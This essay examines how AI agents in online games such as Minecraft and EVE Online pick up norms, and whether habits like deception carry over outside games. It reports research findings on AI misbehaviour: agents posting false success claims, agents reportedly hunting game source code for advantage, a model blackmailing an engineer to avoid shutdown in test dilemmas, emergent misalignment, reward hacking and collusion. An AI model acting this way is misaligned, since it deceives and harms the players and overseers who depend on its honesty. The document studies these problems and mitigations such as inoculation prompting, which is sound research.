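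Gaslight trolls exploit a filter's dependence on honest labels for similar material. If nobody ever labels a certain coded insult correctly, the filter has no evidence against the people who call it harmless. Abuse spread over several messages causes a related problem. Jang, Kim and Park point out in *A New Dataset for Ethical Dialogue Generation in Multi-Turn Conversations* that some attacks can be recognized only from the whole conversation, because each message looks innocent by itself. They trained the chatbot on such attacks directly, so that it relied less on a separate filter.

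Filters also flag harmless speech as abuse. *A Study of Profanity Effect in Sentiment Analysis* notes that a single sentence often doesn't show whether a swear word expresses anger or only emphasis. Judging users over many messages corrects random mistakes but makes systematic ones worse. The table shows how often the user filter from the example would reject someone, assuming each message has the same chance of being flagged.

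| Chance of a flag per message | Rejected after 10 messages | Rejected after 50 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (a typical helper) | 7% | 1% |
| 30% (the troll) | 62% | 92% |
| 30% (an honest player whose dialect the classifier misreads) | 62% | 92% |

With more messages, the filter gets better at telling the typical helper from the troll, but it also rates the dialect speaker as more likely to be a troll. It would make the same mistake with a guild that jokes darkly among friends. An agent trained on the remaining messages would learn the community's norms without these people's contributions. A developer can check for this mistake by having people who know the dialect or the guild review a sample of rejected users. Who should decide which users to trust is a question for the community's government.

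People who are rude to a chatbot aren't necessarily bad teachers, either. When users in BlenderBot's adversarial conversations liked a reply, reviewers agreed that it was good 81% of the time. Xu and colleagues suspect that much of these users' feedback was genuine. Filtering people by their language may therefore exclude different people than filtering them by the accuracy of their feedback.

Filtering by user can also make a community's norms harder to learn. The online horse-riding game Star Stable automatically suspends players based partly on their earlier chat, and a suspension can come up to 30 minutes after the message that triggered it. The operator warns that the last thing a player typed is usually not the cause. An agent like Savarimuthu's, which looks for the offence in the moments before a sanction, would tend to pick the wrong message. The system also doesn't take into account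 who the player was talking to, so it can't distinguish banter with a friend from an insult to a stranger.

### Defences from 2025 and after

xAI and Epic repaired Grok and Darth Vader without sorting helpers from trolls. xAI removed the old instructions, restructured the system and published Grok's new instructions. It had already made Grok's instructions public before the incident, so publishing them is not enough to prevent another one. Epic did not store conversations, which limited how far a bad lesson could spread, and it let parents restrict their children's contact with Vader. Players could also report him for inappropriate chat, as they report each other.

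Not storing conversations protects a character from bad teachers, but also keeps it from learning anything lasting from good ones. Epic has since released Conversations, an experimental tool that lets people who build their own Fortnite games add talking characters based on the same kind of technology. TweakTown reports that these characters adapt to the game and remember actions, and that creators must follow strict safety rules and cannot publish the characters until the tool reaches beta.

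## What language-model agents bring to a game world and pick up there

Cobot arrived in LambdaMOO with nine possible actions and no preference among them, so its developers could trace most of its later habits to the people in the Living Room. The habits of a character built on a language model are harder to trace, because the model has learned a great deal about how people treat each other before the character meets any players. The model's training text probably includes arguments about theft and guides to Minecraft, and its developers have usually trained it further to be helpful and honest. A character that leaves a neighbour's chest alone may have learned to do so on that server or brought the habit with it.

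An agent may even have learned some of a game's customs before it starts playing. EVE Online's players have argued about betrayal on public forums for two decades, so a model trained on those arguments may treat a scam as fair play the first time it logs in.

### Separating what an agent learned from what it brought

Researchers can copy an agent as often as they like, which they can't do with a human newcomer. Suppose they want to know whether time on a Minecraft server changes how often an agent takes diamonds from other people's unlocked chests. They make three copies and test each on the same 100 chests in a separate world. One copy then spends ten days on a server where players treat chests as private, another on a raiding server, and the third alone in an empty world. Afterwards the researchers repeat the test. The numbers below are invented.

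| Where the copy spent ten days | Thefts before | Thefts after | Change | Change beyond that of the copy left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server with private chests | 12 | 5 | −7 | −4 |
| Raiding server | 12 | 45 | +33 | +36 |
| Alone | 12 | 9 | −3 | 0 |

All three copies left 88 chests untouched before they had met anybody, so the players on the peaceful server didn't cause most of the restraint shown by the copy that played there. They didn't cause all of its improvement either, since the copy that played alone also stole less in the second test, perhaps because it had dug up its own diamonds.

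The researchers could then delete each copy's notes, clear its current conversation and test it a third time. If the raider went back to 12 thefts, it had stored the lesson in its notes or the conversation. If it kept stealing at its new rate, the lesson was probably in its trained weights. They would also need several servers of each kind, because one charismatic thief could influence how a whole server behaves.

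Sarkar and colleagues did something similar when they put the same newcomer among villagers who obeyed different chieftains, but the villagers followed scripts. The larger experiments of 2026 used groups of language-model agents and no ordinary players, so they show what such agents bring to a game and what they pick up from each other.

### A ration ledger nobody asked for

In *Agents in Games* (2026), the start-up investor Y Combinator describes how it and a company called Olam Labs put 50 agents into a Minecraft survival world for three hours. The agents all ran on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and had one goal: "Build a thriving civilization." They could send each other private messages, look each other up in a directory, and keep files on a shared machine.

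The agents cut down almost every tree within reach in the first 90 seconds. Then night fell and monsters came out. Of the run's 34 deaths, 22 happened on that first night. An agent that died came back to life straight away and lost only the gear it was carrying, but the agents became much more cautious and spent the following nights huddled in shelters. After the third night their leader, an agent named Ada, told the others to stop optional digging and building and to "idle in lit closed shelters" until somebody gave them a short task.

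With 50 agents to feed, food ran short, and the colony built what Y Combinator calls a pseudo-government, with written rules, permits, appointed operators and a ration ledger. The rules told agents not to harvest unripe wheat, to replant at once, and to keep enough livestock to breed. An agent named Ines managed the food queue and approved withdrawals from the chests. In one message, Ines granted a hungry agent named Lorcan one cooked cod, on condition that Lorcan ate it, confirmed the effect, left the other fish alone and avoided unnecessary mining. The agents sent about 5,900 messages. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *50个AI代理在《我的世界》建文明* (2026), four of them spent eleven minutes deciding which single agent should spread fertilizer on one wheat field.

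No player had taught these agents to ask before opening a chest, and their goal didn't mention ledgers or permits. They most likely drew on training text about how people handle shortages. If the same agents joined a public server and asked before taking food, an observer could easily conclude that they had learned this from the regular players.

One of the colony's customs did come from its surroundings. Ada became leader because its name was first in the directory that all the agents read, and the others began to message it for approval. If the researchers shuffled the directory and ran the colony again, a different agent should end up in charge, but the ration ledger might well reappear.

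Agents built on earlier models also made rules of this kind. *Project Sid* (2024), by Altera.AL, Ahn, Becker and colleagues, described Minecraft agents that took on specialized roles, followed and changed collective rules, and passed on culture and religion to each other.

### GPT against Claude

If agents bring habits from their training, agents built on different models should behave differently in the same game. Y Combinator and Olam Labs also tested this by having teams of GPT-6.1 Sol agents play against teams of agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. One of the games was Bed Wars, a Minecraft contest in which each team tries to destroy the other team's bed and protect its own, which lets its dead players return. 凤凰网 reports that with ten agents a side, the GPT team used more aggressive and more complicated tactics, while the Claude team mostly defended.

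The other game was Mindustry, which combines building factories with fighting off attackers. Fifty agents played on each side, and GPT won six of seven matches. Two evenly matched teams would produce a result at least that lopsided about one time in eight, so the score is weak evidence that GPT agents are better at the game. According to the researchers, the GPT agents divided the work finely and messaged each other constantly, like a swarm, while the Claude agents seemed to have a single leader and reached agreement more democratically.

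Aggression in Bed Wars isn't griefing, because both teams joined to destroy beds. The same model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also far from aggressive in the colony, where its agents hid underground and rationed fish. An agent therefore brings to a game a set of responses to different situations more than a fixed temperament, and a developer who had watched only one of these games would have misjudged how the model behaves in the other.

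When the agents' tool for breaking blocks stopped working, the GPT agents worked out what was wrong and passed a workaround to their teammates, while some of the Claude agents concluded that the blocks were unbreakable and gave up. The GPT agents' persistence was useful there, but on a server where software locks the chests, it could lead them to look for a way around the locks.

The evidence on outright cheating is thinner. ClawBeat's *50 AI agents tried to build a thriving Minecraft civilization* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an article by the technology site ZDNet, reports that the GPT agents looked for source code that would give them an advantage, while the Claude agents did not exploit the games' mechanics. A summary this far removed from the experiment is poor evidence about either model's honesty. If the claim is right, it matters a good deal for online worlds, because even EVE's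 players, who put up with betrayal, don't accept tampering with the software.

Fortune (2026) describes another experiment, which gave agents more opportunity to wrong each other. Each simulated society had ten agents, more than 40 locations, scarce resources and elections. The society run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most stable. All the societies had the same laws against theft, destroying property and deception, so the laws can't explain the difference. The models may explain it, but chance can also make societies of interacting agents turn out differently, and only repeated runs with each model would rule that out.

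### Four agents and a dragon

Google DeepMind's Minecraft experiment had fewer agents and a much longer run. Four copies of one agent finished the game by killing its final monster, the Ender Dragon (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*). They took 27 hours and 14 minutes and died 605 times. Each agent played by writing short programs for Mineflayer, a free library that controls a Minecraft character, and reading the text that came back. No person gave them input during the run.

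The agents had one paragraph of instructions about the game, which allowed any means within the rules of survival mode and left the players to "decide how to share the work". They also had general instructions to be honest, to keep lessons in a shared memory, and not to exploit flaws in the environment, but nobody had mentioned chests or rescues to them.

The agents still shared their goods. Ten minutes in, one called janesick proposed a division of labour, another replied with a different plan, and the four soon settled into roles. After five and a half hours they had 15 ender pearls in a shared chest. Players use pearls to make Eyes of Ender, which they need to reach the dragon. Later an agent called auratian drowned while carrying all twelve of the team's eyes. Items dropped at death disappear after a few minutes, so auratian and janesick both sent a third agent, bulicame, the exact location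 and the deadline. Bulicame picked them all up with two and a half minutes to spare and later placed them in the portal.

On a public server, returning a dead player's belongings would be a courtesy, because the finder could keep them. Here all four agents had the same goal, and losing the eyes would have set everyone back by hours, so the finder had nothing to gain by keeping them. The rescue shows that the agents could organise help quickly, but not that they would help a stranger. To test that, the researchers could add a fifth player with a different goal and see whether anyone returned its things.

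The team's record on honesty is also harder to interpret than it looks. One second after burning to death, janesick reported coming back with twelve blaze powder, another ingredient of the eyes, and a teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. Auratian once announced a success that hadn't happened, then withdrew the claim two minutes later, explaining that "my previous chat was an unguarded script branch", meaning that it had written the announcement into a program in advance and the program had posted it without checking whether it was true. Its teammates could read such an explanation and carry on, but human players who had acted on the announcement might have called auratian a liar.

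Playing through programs would also make agents slow to respond to people. Each agent saw the chat only in the output of its next program, and the median program ran for 33.5 seconds. If a player told one of these agents to stop digging up a garden, it might keep digging for another half a minute.

Some of what the team did would also break the rules of many public Minecraft servers, which ban players for using software to see ore through rock. Mineflayer gave the agents data on which blocks lay behind solid rock, and the agents read the dragon's internal state from the game to plan their attacks. Faldor and colleagues list this information among the limits of their result, since human players can't see it. An agent used to having such information in a private world would need someone to tell it not to use it on those servers.

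The two groups differed in how much they communicated and how they responded to danger. Y Combinator's colonists sent about 39 messages per agent per hour, compared with about two for the Gemini agents. The colonists died less than once each on average and became timid, while the Gemini agents died about 150 times each and kept going back into danger. The different models may explain some of this, but so may the different goals, because killing a dragon requires leaving shelter. Nobody has run the GPT agents with the dragon goal or the Gemini agents with the colony's, so the effects of model and goal can't be separated. Faldor and colleagues also report only one run, and their agents already knew a great deal about Minecraft from training.

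### How an agent picks up a local custom

The Gemini run clearly shows how a habit spreads through notes. Nineteen minutes in, an agent called gyldenia found a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting command and warned the others. All four agents then used a short code workaround, which appeared in 655 of their programs. After a flying monster destroyed a pile of dropped items, auratian posted a rule for the team, and two minutes later janesick added the cause and a fix. None of this changed the model's weights, so four fresh copies without the notes would have had to make the same mistakes again.

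A social custom can spread in the same way. Suppose a player tells an agent, "We always knock before going into a house here." If the agent writes this in shared notes, every other agent on the server may start knocking too, including those that have never met the player.

However, agents have to keep their notes short, and shortening the notes changes what they convey. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes this in AI Village, a project in which language-model agents work together over many sessions. When an agent's memory file gets too long, the agent summarizes it and starts the next session with the summary. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, wrote that its memory "preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle". Agents sometimes repeat work they have forgotten, or act on a conclusion that seems settled only because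 the summary left out the doubts about it.

Norms are especially easy to damage like this because they depend so much on their conditions. An agent might first write, "Greta says I can take iron from the blue chest while she is away this week." After one summary this could become "Greta lets me take iron from the blue chest", and after another, "The blue chest is free to use." The agent now mistakes a neighbour's limited favour for general permission and may steal from her as a result, even though no one lied to it or tried to corrupt it. It can no longer check the original conversation.

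Other agents forget too quickly for this to happen. SIMA 2, Google DeepMind's agent for playing many different 3D games, runs on the company's Gemini models. It sees the same screen as a player, takes instructions in ordinary language, and acts through keyboard and mouse. Its memory is short, so it could apologize for walking into a house, knock at the next one, and an hour later walk in without knocking. Its neighbours might think this rude, since a person who had apologized would remember.

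### How a stubborn few can change a custom

Short memories have a less obvious effect on groups. Suppose everyone on a large server knocks before entering, and each agent does whatever it saw in most of its last five encounters. Then a clan arrives whose members always walk straight in and never change. If the clan makes up a share c of the population, and a share x of everyone currently walks in, the share in the next round is:

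next x = c + (1 − c) × P(at least 3 of 5 encounters show someone walking in)

When the clan makes up 10% of the population, very few agents happen to meet three of its members in five encounters. The share walking in settles at about 11%, and most agents keep knocking. When the clan makes up 16%, the share settles at about 23%. At 17%, more than four-fifths of the population still starts out knocking, but each new convert makes further converts a little more likely, and the share rises until the whole server walks in.

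The tipping point depends on how much the agents remember.

| Encounters each agent remembers | Share of stubborn members needed to overturn the custom |
|---|---|
| 1 | any share at all |
| 3 | about 11% |
| 5 | about 17% |
| 9 | about 22% |

When agents have very long memories, the share of the group that a determined minority needs in order to convert the rest approaches one half. Agents with short memories soon forget any one prank, but a group of them is easier to convert. The minority could be a griefer clan or a few patient regulars who keep knocking on doors on a server where everyone else walks straight in.

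Real agents wouldn't follow such a simple rule. A language model may give a written rule more weight than five encounters, or its training may lead it to reject a cruel custom no matter how many people follow it. The calculation also assumes that everyone meets everyone else equally often, but players mostly meet their friends.

### The plan for EVE Online

Experiments without ordinary players leave out the people whose norms an embedded agent would have to learn. Cobot's developers could measure how residents treated it over many months, including who rewarded which remark. A comparable study of language-model agents would have to record how they behaved towards players before and after a long stay, and whether players kept trading with them and inviting them along.

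Google DeepMind's plan for EVE Online could eventually provide this. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) sets out three stages, agreed with the game's maker, Fenris Creations. The research begins in an offline copy of EVE Online, where agents can't affect live players. It then moves to EVE Frontier, a related game in which people and agents can share a lasting world. The third stage, bringing agents into EVE Online itself and the shooting game EVE Vanguard, would be considered only when their capabilities are mature.

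The plan treats the limits on memory as a research problem. Its goals include learning new skills without losing old ones, recalling things from far outside a model's context window, planning over months or years, and handling cooperation, competition and negotiation among many participants. An agent that could do all this would be much better than SIMA 2 at learning a corporation's customs, and also better at carrying out EVE's long-planned heists.

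Researchers could compare what an agent brings with what it learns by testing it as it leaves the offline copy and again after it has lived among people in EVE Frontier. However, if agents trade only with each other in the offline copy, they may settle on customs that no human player shares, such as believing every offer or attacking every stranger, and take these into EVE Frontier.

In EVE Frontier, an agent can't rely on what it has read about older games, because the rules can change and the world contains programmable objects called Smart Assemblies. The agent can find out by trial what it can do with an object, but not whether the object's owner will resent what it does. A norm it learns there may also not hold in EVE Online, whose players have had more than twenty years to develop their own.

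Moufarek and Bolton name no test for deciding when agents are ready for the live games. They write of mature capabilities, but a very capable agent can still treat other players badly. Players may want something different again. BBC Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village* reports that the company behind a large Minecraft experiment found its agents "too autonomous" for users, who preferred assistants that did what they asked. In a shared world, such an assistant might empty other players' chests if its owner asked it to.

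Aura Guidance, a product of the partnership, already draws on EVE's players, though it isn't an embedded agent. It uses Gemini to help new pilots, with knowledge taken from real questions and answers in the game's Rookie Help. Most of the answers come from players who choose to help beginners, and they are probably kinder to newcomers than the average pilot. Somebody still has to check that the advice is honest, because the game allows scams.

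## Whether habits learned in a game carry over outside it

Suppose a developer trains an agent on the chat logs of EVE Online's best scammers. The agent learns to offer to double people's money and then keep what they send. EVE's players accept such betrayals as part of the game, so the agent has learned a local custom correctly. But it may have learned to deceive people only in EVE Online or to deceive people in general, and the logs are equally consistent with both because every line comes from EVE. The developer can find out which one the agent learned only by watching it somewhere else, for example when someone asks it for advice about a used car.

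Researchers use the term "transfer" for behaviour that is learned in one setting and appears in another. Transfer can be partial. For example, an agent that learns to scam players in one game might scam people in every game it plays, but not outside games.

### Where a game ends

The Dutch historian Johan Huizinga thought play had borders. *Homo Ludens* (2022), a rereading of Huizinga's book of that name, quotes a definition in which play has fixed limits of time and place, its rules are "freely accepted but absolutely binding", and players know that it differs from ordinary life. Game scholars call the space inside these borders the "magic circle". If the borders keep game habits from carrying over, lying at poker is not evidence that a player lies at home.

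Critics object that games and ordinary life affect each other, as the title of *Erasing the magic circle* (2012) suggests. The game designer Eric Zimmerman replies that Huizinga never claimed that the two were completely separate. Huizinga's own list of places set apart from ordinary life includes temples and courts of justice as well as card tables and tennis courts, and a court's verdict has effects outside the courtroom.

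Online worlds are probably less separate from the rest of life than card games are. Myers lost friends of several years over Twixt's tactics, and the EVE players who robbed an alliance leader had first spent a year befriending her. Players can also talk about their jobs and illnesses in the same channels where they trade and scam, so a single conversation can move in and out of the game. An agent that had learned exactly what EVE allows would lie to a player about the value of a ship, but answer honestly a minute later when the same player asked whether two medicines were safe to take together.

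### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a language model can generalize very broadly from narrow training material. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. In each example, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model about other things, such as how to make money quickly.

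The fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the examples. This effect is called emergent misalignment. About 20% of the model's answers were misaligned (harmful, deceptive or hostile to people), rising to 65% when the researchers worded the questions to resemble a coding task. Models trained on secure code did not show this broad misbehaviour, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it.

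Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe emergent misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. They found that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning helped to predict how well it would answer afterwards. The training examples don't have to be harmful. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced some emergent misalignment with examples of strange tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. An agent that learns a guild's odd customs could therefore become misaligned in other ways too.

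A study that Anthropic published in November 2025 is closer to a game, because its models learned to cheat for a reward. They were trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks and found ways to get the reward without doing the work properly. They also became misaligned more broadly. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic then gave these models ordinary safety training, after which the misbehaviour disappeared in tests that resembled a chat, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. An agent embedded in an online world also acts, so chatting with it would be a poor test of what it had learned.

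### Telling the model that the act is allowed

Betley's experiment included another comparison, which matters more for games. The assistant's answers contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on these examples showed almost no broad misbehaviour. The assistant was no longer tricking anybody, and the models seem to have learned a different lesson from the same code.

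Two teams turned this into a method called inoculation prompting. During training, they add an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, and they leave the instruction out when they use the model. Tan and colleagues demonstrated the method by training GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters, which normally teaches a model both habits. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals fairly often but still answered in English.

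The same team added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three sets of examples that normally cause emergent misalignment, including the insecure code. This removed almost all the broad misbehaviour. An instruction that mentioned coding but not the hidden errors did not work, so the wording had to describe what was wrong.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the examples less surprising. Suppose a model lies in 1% of its answers, and a training example contains a lie. The model's surprise, measured as minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the lie, is:

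−ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6

If the example also says that lying is part of a game, the model might already give the lie a probability of 30%:

−ln 0.30 ≈ 1.2

Training adjusts the weights to reduce this surprise. With the statement, there is much less surprise to reduce, so training pushes the model less towards lying in general. The probabilities here are invented, but they fit a finding by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title. Instructions that were better at producing the bad behaviour before training were usually better at preventing the model from learning it.

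One of their tests used real hostility between people. They trained a small model on 24,000 replies that were both persuasive and abusive, taken from a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. Four of the five instructions they tried during training, such as one asking for a "very mean and disrespectful" reply, made the model less abusive afterwards than asking it to be nice when in use. The fifth, which asked for a reply that would set off a moderation system, didn't help.

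The method can be fragile. In a test on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". In early experiments, the protection also seemed to weaken as training went on, which would matter for an agent that learns from players for months.

Both teams trained models to copy examples. Anthropic's study used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning, where it cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%, and the company has started to use it in training Claude. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) also tested the method with reinforcement learning. Adding extra instructions to every prompt made a model trained without safeguards much more misaligned, but barely changed one trained with inoculation prompting.

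### When the permission is real

The permissions in these experiments are mostly fictions. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to cheat on programming tasks, but tells it during training that it may, so that the habit won't spread to other situations. EVE Online's operator does let players scam each other, so a developer could truthfully state that permission at the top of every training log from the game.

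Labelling the training data with the game's name might be enough to keep a model from carrying its habits outside the game, if the model already knows what the game is like. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You are Bob" kept a model from learning Spanish as a general habit, but only after they had taught it that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. A model that has read EVE's forums probably already connects the game's name with treachery. It wouldn't know the norms of a private Minecraft server, so that label would have to explain that raiding is accepted there.

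In the laboratory, the researchers got good behaviour by removing the instruction when they used the model. A developer whose agent plays EVE can't do this, because each time the agent logs in, it meets the cues that accompanied the lies in its training.

Dubiński and colleagues tested what happens when such cues return. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions came with a note about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect.

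Another of their experiments closely resembles a deception game. The researchers told models to answer trivia questions wrongly on purpose, "as if playing a game", and to answer every other request honestly. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B on 6,000 of the resulting lies, with the instruction attached, then asked the models unrelated questions under the same instruction. Neither model gave any misaligned answers before fine-tuning. The table shows the share of misaligned answers afterwards.

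| Model | Trained on its own lies | Trained on the other model's lies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.1% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15.1% | 16.1% |

The instruction allowed only wrong answers to trivia, but the models had learned to misbehave "in the game" far beyond that, including on unrelated questions that weren't trivia. In EVE, the equivalent would be an agent that lies about the medicines as well as the ship. The bad habit would stay inside the game, but the people playing would still be exposed to it.

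The source of the lies also matters. In a follow-up, DeepSeek's rate of misaligned answers was 0.2% after training on lies close to what it would have written itself, and 8.7% after training on lies much less like its own writing. Human players' chat is probably unlike what a model would write, so an agent that copies scammers' logs may be at more risk than one that learns to bluff from its own games. Letting a model reason about the instruction before each lie, and training it on that reasoning too, also lowered the rate. With this change, DeepSeek gave 3.1% misaligned answers after training on Qwen's lies.

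Reminding the agent that it has left the game may not be a reliable safeguard. In a test with a different bad habit, an instruction that meant the opposite of the one originally permitting the habit sometimes brought it back, apparently because the two were worded similarly.

### Training on games of deception

The trivia lies were only described as a game, but other researchers have trained models on real games. One is Werewolf, in which a few players are secretly werewolves and must convince the others that they are not. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025) describes its Werewolf model's bluffing as "fundamentally different from real-world deception" and says that such abilities should stay in games. Poker players would also distinguish bluffing from real deception, but only a test outside the game can show whether a trained model keeps the two apart.

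Teaching a model to deceive is also harder than one might expect. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) trained models on six such games, with a reward of 1 if the model's side won and 0 if it lost. The model played both honest and deceitful roles. In Werewolf, its average reward rose as high as 0.88 during training but ended at about 0.38. In Spyfall, where players question each other to expose a spy, the average reward stayed fairly flat. A single result at the end of a long game provided little information about which of the model's remarks had helped.

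The training worked better when the researchers rewarded a specific skill. In the game Avalon, one model's accuracy at identifying which side each player was on rose from 55% to 78%. That skill would help a scammer choose a target, or a victim spot the scammer. Models could also learn to sway votes, though less reliably. All of these tests took place inside games, so they don't show what a model would carry over to other settings.

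Some work on competition also leaves open whether habits carry over. When El and Zou trained models to win simulated elections, a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation. The models produced it while campaigning, so the result doesn't show how they would behave with no votes to win.

Telling an agent that it may lie can increase its lying in the current game, even if the same words in its training data would make it less likely to lie elsewhere. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) had agents announce their plans in a game about managing a shared environment, then compared each announcement with what the agent then did. Without permission to lie, 44% of announcements were false, compared with 65% with permission. Most of the increase came from agents that named one target and attacked another. Some of the false announcements may have been changes of plan.

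A direct test of transfer would train one copy of a model to play the wolves in Werewolf, another to play only honest villagers, and a third on a game with nothing to hide. Researchers would then ask all three to sell a used car with a known fault and to report on a task they had failed. If only the copy trained as a wolf lied about the car, its deceit would have carried over from the game. If all three lied, competition might be the cause, or the model might have been dishonest before the training.

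### Whether good habits carry over

Oliveira and colleagues' agents learned altruism in a kitchen game, and it carried over to a donation task only after the researchers translated the values by hand. Research on language models gives a better idea of which good habits carry over.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fictional dilemmas in which it could reach a goal by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Across three such tests, the model misbehaved 22% of the time. The researchers then trained copies of it on different material, measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

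| Training material | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with reasoning about the values involved | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of good behaviour in situations much like the test made surprisingly little difference by itself. Explaining the reasons for the behaviour helped far more. Examples in which the model advised a person facing a dilemma were the least similar to the test, but they worked as well as 28 times as much material about the model's own dilemmas. The copy of the model trained on this advice also did best overall in a broader assessment. By contrast, training on dilemmas like those in the test improved test scores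 more than it improved behaviour elsewhere.

The advice had to be good. The misbehaviour rate was 19% when the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

An agent trained on recordings of players walking past chests is in a similar position to the copy that saw only good conduct. It might learn more about property from conversations in which a player asks whether to take a neighbour's diamonds and gets an answer that considers the neighbour. None of these experiments tried this in Minecraft, and Anthropic's tests concerned much graver acts than theft from a chest.

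Anthropic also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. This training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail, so good habits can carry over to situations very different from the ones in which a model learned them. In later experiments, the benefits of the documents survived reinforcement learning.

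Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a dilemma had a name other than Claude. The researchers suspect that the model partly departed from its trained character and drew instead on fiction about AIs in its training data. An agent embedded in a game usually has another name too, and often a backstory, so Claude playing a bandit called Gorak may not show some of the good habits its developers trained into it.

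### Agents that only keep notes

All these forms of training change a model's weights. An agent that learns only through its conversation and notes can't become misaligned in quite this way, but its behaviour in a game can still affect what it says about other things.

In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), Chang, Luss and colleagues had language models play five rounds of games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if they all cooperate than if they all betray. No training took place. Before and after each game, the models answered yes-or-no questions about their character. The table shows the change in two traits, in percentage points, under two conditions. In the first, all three players had neutral instructions. In the second, one opponent was told to be kind and the other to win by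 any means, including lying.

| Model | Agreeableness, neutral opponents | Agreeableness, mixed opponents | Machiavellianism, neutral opponents | Machiavellianism, mixed opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −9 | −15 | +14 | +25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −17 | −32 | +6 | +36 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +4 | +3 | −9 | −8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

After the games, two of the four models described themselves as noticeably nastier, especially if they had faced a ruthless opponent. The other two did not. This is a reason for caution about some models, but it doesn't show a general rule. The finding also rests on models agreeing with ruthless statements, which isn't the same as betraying someone.

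Repeating the original instructions during play made matters worse for several models, perhaps partly because those instructions began by calling the model a competitive game player. Reminding a model of the kinder views it had expressed before the game worked much better. DeepSeek's Machiavellianism fell by 2 points with these reminders, but rose by 38 when the researchers only repeated the instructions.

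Agents can also pick up habits by watching each other. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) took models trained not to collude and put eight agents at a time into games where they could see what the others had done. Over three rounds, collusion spread by imitation in some set-ups and fell to nearly zero in others. An agent's training therefore doesn't determine how it will behave after it has watched other agents.

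Notes have a great advantage over weights because people can delete them. In Chang's experiment, every game began with new agents, so no hostility carried over from the previous game. Removing a lesson from a model's weights is much less certain. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model then passed the standard test almost perfectly, but it still gave some misaligned answers when a prompt looked like a coding task.

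Deleting a lesson works only if every copy is deleted. Notes also bring lessons into any game where the agent reads them. If an agent uses one notebook for both EVE Online and a children's Minecraft server, it will sooner or later read "people here enjoy being tricked" while playing Minecraft. The agent can't tell that the note doesn't apply there unless the note names the game it came from.

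## How community governance can shape what agents learn

By default, the developer or whoever runs the server decides what an agent may write in its notes, whose rewards count and which logs developers train it on, but players can claim a say in these decisions. LambdaMOO's residents once tried to govern their whole world, and their experience is a good guide to how well players could govern an agent.

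### The Bungle case

One Monday night in March 1993, a character called Mr. Bungle attacked other characters in LambdaMOO's living room. He used a program called a voodoo doll, which printed actions under other characters' names without their players typing anything, to make two characters, legba and Starsinger, appear to take part in violent sexual acts. He stopped only when another player trapped him in a virtual cage. *A Rape in Cyberspace* (1993), by Julian Dibbell in The Village Voice, made the case famous.

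Two days later, legba asked for Mr. Bungle to be "toaded", which in LambdaMOO meant deleting both the character and the account. As many as 50 players supported this over the next 24 hours, and about a dozen opposed it. But only the administrators, called wizards, could delete anyone, and they had withdrawn from social disputes a few months earlier. Pavel Curtis, LambdaMOO's founder, had announced that the wizards would act only as technicians and carry out what the community decided, but the community had no procedure for making decisions.

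About 30 people met on the third evening to discuss what to do. Some argued that nobody could punish Mr. Bungle because no rule forbade what he had done, and others wanted the wizards to take charge again. A third group preferred the "gag" command, which hides a character's words from the person who uses it, but everyone else in a public room would still have seen the attack. The meeting ended without a decision, and JoeFeedback, one of the wizards present, then deleted Mr. Bungle on his own authority.

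An agent that learned only from bans would have struggled to interpret this ban, since a single administrator imposed it without a rule or a vote. The players' messages were much clearer evidence of what they thought.

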